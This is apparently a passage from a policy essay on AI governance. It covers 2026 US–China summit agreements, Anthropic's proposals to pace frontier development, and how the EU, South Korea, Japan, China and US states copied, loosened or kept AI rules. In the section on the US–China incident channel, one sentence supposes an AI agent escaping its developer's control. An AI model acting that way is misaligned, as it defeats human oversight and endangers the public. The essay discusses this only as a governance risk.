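The model has only one round, leaves out elections, and assumes that the race ends as soon as one state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues note that practical obstacles such as verification could still prevent a pause that suits both states. More openness may not always help, and they cite earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman which found that developers who know too much about a rival's progress may skimp on safety. Fernández Domingos and Han do recommend more transparency, but to reassure rivals that development is safe. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival is following safety rules, without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough, might satisfy both concerns.

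### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

President Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments then said they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

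The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

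A more specific commitment emerged the next day. In a television interview after returning from China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

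A channel for reporting incidents barely slows either country down. It could reduce D, for example if one government quickly warned the other about an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control. But because neither country gives up much, the agreement is little evidence of whether they would accept a safety rule that required a real sacrifice. Keeping humans involved in military decisions could be a larger sacrifice, since a person may slow a weapon's response. Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping humans involved.

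The American rule on chips in offshore data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two governments were willing to discuss shared dangers while competing for the computing power that determines who leads.

### What developers proposed

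Some American developers have asked for limits that would slow them down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that Anthropic had always tried to get companies to compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top", but that this was no longer enough. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call and that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

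The same essay asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile response from China's commerce ministry. Any government would probably object to losing access to chips, whatever it thought about safety.

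Roussel and colleagues' model shows why Amodei's two requests can conflict. Chip controls widen the American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down but also gives China more to gain from racing while the United States holds back. A slowdown that depends on keeping China far behind may therefore be hard for Beijing to join, even if it is easy for Washington to adopt. Supporters could reply that a weak enough rival cannot catch up even if it races. That requires the controls to hold, and Chinese companies have already found ways around earlier ones.

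In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, considers the most novel idea to be a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. The rest depends on Congress, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals met a chilly reception outside the company.

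| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Both governments say they agreed to establish it |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Reported as agreed, without details |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed according to Bessent, with no explanation of how it will work |
| Slower progress on capabilities | Proposed by Amodei and backed by other developers |
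| American law on pacing AI development | Proposed to Congress |
| 14-day limit on AI that builds AI | In use at Anthropic, according to Parekh |

Anthropic's proposals are partly self-interested, because the company would benefit if its competitors had to accept the same delays. The proposals could still be effective, but an American law would not bind developers in China, and an accident there could harm Americans.

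Anthropic's 14-day limit is the only one of these measures reported to be slowing a developer down already. If Anthropic stays among the leaders while observing it, other companies may conclude that they could accept a similar delay without falling behind.

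## What governments have copied, loosened and kept in their AI laws

Since 2022 governments have passed and amended enough AI laws to test the four views about rivalry. Laws change more slowly than voluntary limits, which a company can abandon as soon as they look expensive. Each change to a law also leaves a dated text, a voting record and usually some official reasons.

### What each explanation predicts

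A government that changes its AI law may be trying to keep companies from leaving, copying a successful country, giving in to a stronger one, or dealing with a problem that other countries happen to share. These explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should come before the change | What the new law should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | Rivals loosen their rules, or companies threaten to leave | Delays and exemptions, mainly for rules that companies can escape by moving |
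| Imitation | Another country with the rule visibly succeeds | Borrowed categories, definitions or numbers |
| Coercion | A stronger country applies pressure over trade or security | Concessions on the points that country complained about |
| Independent problem-solving | A shock hits several countries at once | Similar aims, in wording that fits each country's older laws |

The arbitrage explanation is that companies that can relocate push governments to loosen their rules, while the imitation explanation is that governments copy what works. Sceptics would expect governments to solve problems mostly on their own. If rivalry rewards power, we would expect strong countries to coerce weaker ones, but we would also expect a government to loosen its own rules whenever it fears its country will lose rank, even if no company threatens to leave. Because both rivalry and arbitrage can lead governments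 to loosen rules, loosening alone isn't enough to tell which is at work.

The official reasons for changing an AI law are weak evidence of why it changed, since a minister who gave way to a tariff threat would rarely say so. Which rules a government changed and which it left alone are better evidence.

### The EU's delay and its new ban

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also sets separate requirements for general-purpose models. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the requirements for general-purpose models in August 2025.

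The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties before they had applied. The date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028, a year longer than before.

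EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that recitals are not binding on their own but that courts use them to interpret the articles. The recitals of the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), say that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had presented its proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens.

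The two members who led the law through Parliament also explained it differently. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Arba Kokalari said lawmakers were "pressing the pause button" to make it simpler to build technology companies in Europe "and to stay in Europe". Michael McNamara said the aim was legal certainty and that the Act's structure remained in place. Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

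Late standards are a good explanation for the delay itself. A company can hardly prove that its software is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy. Lawmakers also did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, and those duties depend much less on the missing standards.

But several permanent changes would lighten the burden even if every standard had arrived on time. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger nobody. Makers of machinery now need to follow only the safety rules for their own sector. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Concessions for small companies now also cover somewhat larger ones. Concern about competitiveness explains these changes better than late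 standards do.

Regulatory arbitrage doesn't explain the choice of rules well, because a company that leaves the EU must still meet the duties for high-risk AI if it sells there. But companies can withhold products from Europe, and founders can start their businesses elsewhere. Kokalari's remark suggests that some legislators feared departures, whether or not the rules were likely to cause them.

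The Omnibus even made arbitrage inside the EU harder. If a company or its corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the Commission's AI Office will usually be the system's only supervisor. The Commission will likewise supervise AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. These companies therefore have less to gain from settling in the member state with the most relaxed regulator. The AI Office can open its own sandbox, which may reduce the risk, raised by Ahern, that companies will shop around among national ones.

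Coercion is harder to judge. Vance criticised European regulation in February 2025. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. In August, Trump threatened tariffs against countries with digital taxes and rules that he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November. American officials and European companies pushed in the same direction within a few months of each other, so it is unclear from the order of events whose pressure mattered.

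The same Omnibus added a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on nudification apps, which produce fake nude or sexual images of real people. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not sell systems designed to make such images, or general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Developers can still build models with the underlying capability, so the rule requires safeguards more than it limits research.

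Breaking the ban can lead to the Act's highest fine, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). On the day the ban took effect, a grace period also ended for older generative systems, whose providers must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The EU was therefore tightening some AI rules at the end of 2026 while holding back others.

Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the nudification ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Around the start of 2026, users generated sexualised images of women and children with Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British media regulator opened an investigation into X, the platform where the images appeared. These governments responded to the same event with different legal tools, as would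 be expected if each were solving the problem independently. The British government had already announced in December 2025 that it planned to ban nudification tools, so the scandal may have sped up some rules that were coming anyway.

### Countries that copied the EU's risk categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is often called the world's second comprehensive AI law. It regulates "high-impact" AI, similar to the EU's high-risk category, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. But the Act has no list of banned uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), less than a thousandth of the EU's.

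Enforcement has also been gentle. Sim (2026), in *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act Is a Reference Case for Global Regulation*, reports that the government focused on guidance rather than punishment in the first year, and that Amazon's cloud company recommends this approach to other countries. A company's praise for mild enforcement could help the law spread, but it is not evidence that the law works.

An amendment in force since July requires public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and supports people who have difficulty using AI (Edaily, 2026). Industry complained that the criteria for high-impact AI were unclear. In November, critics cited in *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (Kim, 2026) said the law also left victims without adequate procedures when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. Ten days earlier, a presidential committee had decided to amend the Basic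 Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (Kim, 2026, *AI Legislation to Put Amending Existing Laws First*). Defence is an exception because the Basic Act does not cover it, and the government plans a separate law.

Brazil and Vietnam borrowed the idea of risk categories too. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would ban some uses of AI and regulate high-risk ones. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law with three risk levels in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026.

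These countries seem to have copied a rule before it had produced any results they could learn from. South Korea's assembly and Brazil's Senate voted about two months before even the EU's bans applied. Vietnam's assembly voted three weeks after the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which no company in Europe will have to meet before December 2027.

The EU also doesn't look like a model of success in AI, as many of its own politicians complain, so selective imitation in the strict sense does not explain the borrowing. Lawmakers may have trusted the EU's reputation as a regulator, wanted their exporters to face familiar rules, or needed a template.

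There is little sign that coercion shaped the Korean Act. In a November 2025 trade statement with the United States, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules. The statement named network fees and online platforms but not AI.

### Japan and China

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI, which took full effect that September. The law creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the law sets no penalties. The government argued that Japan lagged in developing and using AI, that the public was uneasy about it, and that existing laws could deal with most of the harm.

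In early 2024, a group within Japan's governing party proposed binding rules for the most powerful models, but lawmakers dropped the idea. A Japanese expert panel recommended a light law in December 2024, a month before Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order. The stated reasons also fit a fear of falling behind better than a response to American deregulation. Japan had no binding AI law to loosen, so this is a case of a government declining to tighten its rules.

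China has regulated AI one kind of service at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (such as fake video) and generative AI took effect between March 2022 and August 2023 (Wu, 2025, *Techno-Federalism*). According to Wu, they serve to strengthen the Communist Party's control over information and make the country technologically self-sufficient. In September 2025 China added detailed rules for labelling AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. The government included a single, comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 but had dropped it by 2025.

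Governments can respond to the same shock with different rules. Wu cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang on the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal made Chinese officials more worried about how recommendation algorithms could affect political debate, and they responded by tightening censorship rather than strengthening privacy.

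ChatGPT had a similar effect on a larger scale. Within a year of its release in November 2022, Chinese regulators had written rules for generative AI, President Biden had signed an order on AI safety, and European legislators were negotiating duties for general-purpose models. The Chinese rules concentrated on political content, while the American order also dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. This timing fits independent problem-solving, because none of these governments had time to see whether another's rules worked.

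### The United States and its states

Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed another order that, according to Wu, explicitly prioritized keeping US global leadership in AI.

The stated reason fits the view that rivalry rewards power over safety, but party politics explains the timing at least as well. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order. DeepSeek's most famous model, which convinced many Americans that China was catching up, came out only on the day of the revocation.

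Although the order is no longer in force, California, New York and South Korea use its threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models need special safety measures. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at a tenth of that amount. A shared number is stronger evidence of copying than a shared aim, since legislators working separately would be unlikely to choose the same number. All three governments copied the threshold before anyone knew whether the American reporting rule prevented accidents, and South Korea did so after the federal government had abandoned that rule.

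In 2024, California's legislature passed a frontier-AI bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

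New York's governor signed the RAISE Act less than three months later, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, which had not yet taken effect. She presented the result as a common standard for leading technology states while Washington lagged behind. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is weaker than the original bill but stricter than the law New York had before.

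Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones. He argued in the order that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win the AI race.

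Supporters of overriding state AI laws appeal to rivalry with China. The Senate vote shows that this appeal can fail, even in a country competing to lead in AI. Many senators objected because the measure would also have blocked state laws that protect children and artists, so they were not necessarily voting for frontier safety rules.

The table sets the cases side by side. Where two explanations fit about equally well, it gives both.

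| Law and starting date | Borrowed or kept | Dropped or postponed | Main reason lawmakers gave | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties (December 2027 and August 2028) | The Act's risk categories | Earlier dates and part of the scope | Late standards, competitiveness | Problem-solving, fear of falling behind |
| EU nudification ban (December 2026) | The Act's existing system of bans and fines | Nothing | Harm to women and children | Problem-solving after a shock |
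| South Korea's AI Basic Act (January 2026) | EU-style risk category, American threshold | Banned uses and large fines | Growth of the industry and public trust | Copying without evidence of success |
| Vietnam's AI law (March 2026) | EU-style risk levels | Immediate duties for existing systems | Domestic development with control of risks | Copying without evidence of success |
| Brazil's bill (Senate vote, December 2024) | EU-style risk levels and bans | Social media algorithms as a high-risk use | Protection of people's rights | Copying without evidence of success |
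| Japan's AI law (September 2025) | Existing laws and guidelines | Binding rules for powerful models | Slow uptake of AI and public unease | Fear of falling behind |
| China's rules (2022 to 2025) | Control of content | Plans for one comprehensive law | Control of information | Problem-solving |
| US federal order (revoked January 2025) | Not applicable | Reports on safety tests | Global leadership | Rivalry, change of party |
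| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Federal threshold, companies' own safety plans | Audits and shutdown rules | Safety without holding back innovation | Problem-solving, bargaining with companies |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | California's approach | Higher fines and a ban on some releases | A common standard between states | Copying without evidence of success |

### Which countries' strategies resemble one another

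A handful of laws can mislead, so larger collections of documents are useful. In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu compared AI policies from 53 countries, the EU and six organisations in or associated with the United Nations to see whether the policies divide into rival blocs led by great powers.

Singh and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that looks for words that tend to occur together. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and a document is a mixture of topics. A strategy might be 80 per cent about one topic and 20 per cent about another. The results depend on how many topics the researcher asks for and on two other settings, so they built thousands of models with different settings and merged about 2,400 candidate topics into 18.

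Two documents are similar if their mixtures are similar. Singh and colleagues refer to Hellinger distance, a standard way to measure this. If p and q are the shares of each topic in two documents, the distance is

√(½ × Σ(√p − √q)²)

where the sum runs over all topics. It is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for documents with no topic in common. Suppose one country's strategy divides 80 to 20 between two topics and another's divides 60 to 40. Their distance is about 0.16. A third strategy that divides 10 to 90 is about 0.54 from the first.

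The largest cluster contains the EU and 30 countries. Nineteen of the countries are EU members, and the others include India, Singapore, Uganda and Saudi Arabia. Seven Latin American countries share a topic with Spain and Turkey, and the World Bank shares one with several developing countries. The United States, China and Canada each have a topic to themselves. In a later summary, *AI’s Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026), Singh reports that neither the United States nor China clusters with any other state.

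If governments mainly copied the AI leaders, American and Chinese themes should appear in many other countries' strategies, so the study counts against the simplest version of selective imitation. It also does not show two blocs of followers. Singh instead describes countries as learning from one another through many overlapping networks, and gives the example of India Stack, a digital identity and payments system that developing countries widely copy.

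But a shared topic does not show that governments learned from one another. The EU asked its members in 2019 to write AI strategies, which may explain much of the largest cluster. Some of the Latin American similarity may come from language, since one of the characteristic words is "axis", a literal translation of the Spanish *eje*, a common heading in government plans. The method also doesn't test which documents came first. And because strategies are statements of ambition, two governments may write about trustworthy AI in the same words and pass very different laws, or none.

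Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, gives an explanation closer to independent problem-solving. He attributes similar AI priorities among international bodies to shared problems instead of negotiation. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian states. The similar priorities included accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, but the bodies pursued them differently. To make AI decisions open to challenge, for example, ASEAN emphasises telling people when AI affects them, while APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, relies more on officials who authorise its use.

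His own account gives a reason to doubt that the bodies worked independently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published principles for AI in 2019, and the G20 endorsed them as a baseline that national strategies now cite. Many governments also belong to several of these bodies and can carry ideas from one to another. Shared problems probably explain why everybody writes about accountability, but some of the agreement must come from copying.

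### Companies as joint authors of the rules

Wu's *Techno-Federalism* offers an explanation that does not require governments to copy one another. It describes the United States and China as starting from opposite positions and moving partway towards each other. American policy has shifted from free-market principles towards national security, but the federal government leaves much of the work to states and companies. China's central government keeps overall control but gives local governments and companies more room to experiment. Both countries end up with a patchwork of rules in which the technology industry helps to regulate itself.

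Companies gain this role because governments need their technical knowledge and the rules concern chips, cloud services and software that the companies supply. Wu argues that companies also exploit differences between jurisdictions and appeal to local officials who want to protect local businesses. This is regulatory arbitrage within countries, so a company can use it without moving its headquarters abroad.

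California's SB 53 fits Wu's account well. Several leading developers had published their own plans for managing catastrophic risk before the law required one. The law turned this practice of the more careful companies into a duty for all the large developers it covers. Industry influence helped a safety norm spread in this case, although companies had also helped defeat the stronger 2024 bill.

Similar lobbying in the two countries could produce this convergence without any selection between them. Wu also says that each country reacts to the other's moves, so rivalry is part of the explanation too. But Wu's argument is more about who makes the rules than how strict they are. Two governments could both rely on industry and still require very different levels of safety.

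### Which rules have weakened and which have spread

Whether governments have loosened their AI rules depends on the type of rule. They have weakened or delayed broad duties for high-risk uses. The EU postponed them, South Korea adopted a version with very small fines, and Colorado, the first American state with a comparable law, delayed it in 2025 before it took effect. The European Commission also announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

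Labelling rules, by contrast, have spread. China, South Korea, Vietnam and the EU all require a label or notice for AI-generated content, and California has also passed a labelling law. Labels cost developers little and are easy to explain to voters. Rules against sexual deepfakes have also become stricter, and hardly anyone argues that restricting nudification apps makes a country less competitive.

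Transparency requirements for frontier developers have grown from almost nothing, though they are weaker than their supporters first proposed. The US state laws that impose them reach further than the number of jurisdictions suggests, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. The federal government, however, dropped its reporting requirement, so policy is not moving in a single direction even in the country with the strongest models.

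Light rules have spread while burdensome ones have struggled, which supports part of the argument that rivalry between countries penalises burdensome rules. But lobbying would produce the same result even in a country without a rival, because companies fight hardest against the rules that burden them most.

Ten cases can settle little. Suppose arbitrage would lead to a certain kind of loosening 80 per cent of the time, and domestic politics alone would do so 60 per cent of the time. Each case of loosening would then favour arbitrage by 80 to 60, or 1.33 to 1, and it would take eleven independent cases to raise the odds above 20 to 1.

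The actual cases are fewer and far from independent. New York followed California, and three of the other countries drew on the same European model. The most secure conclusion is that the copying so far cannot have selected the rules that work, because legislatures on three continents copied AI rules before those rules had produced any results.
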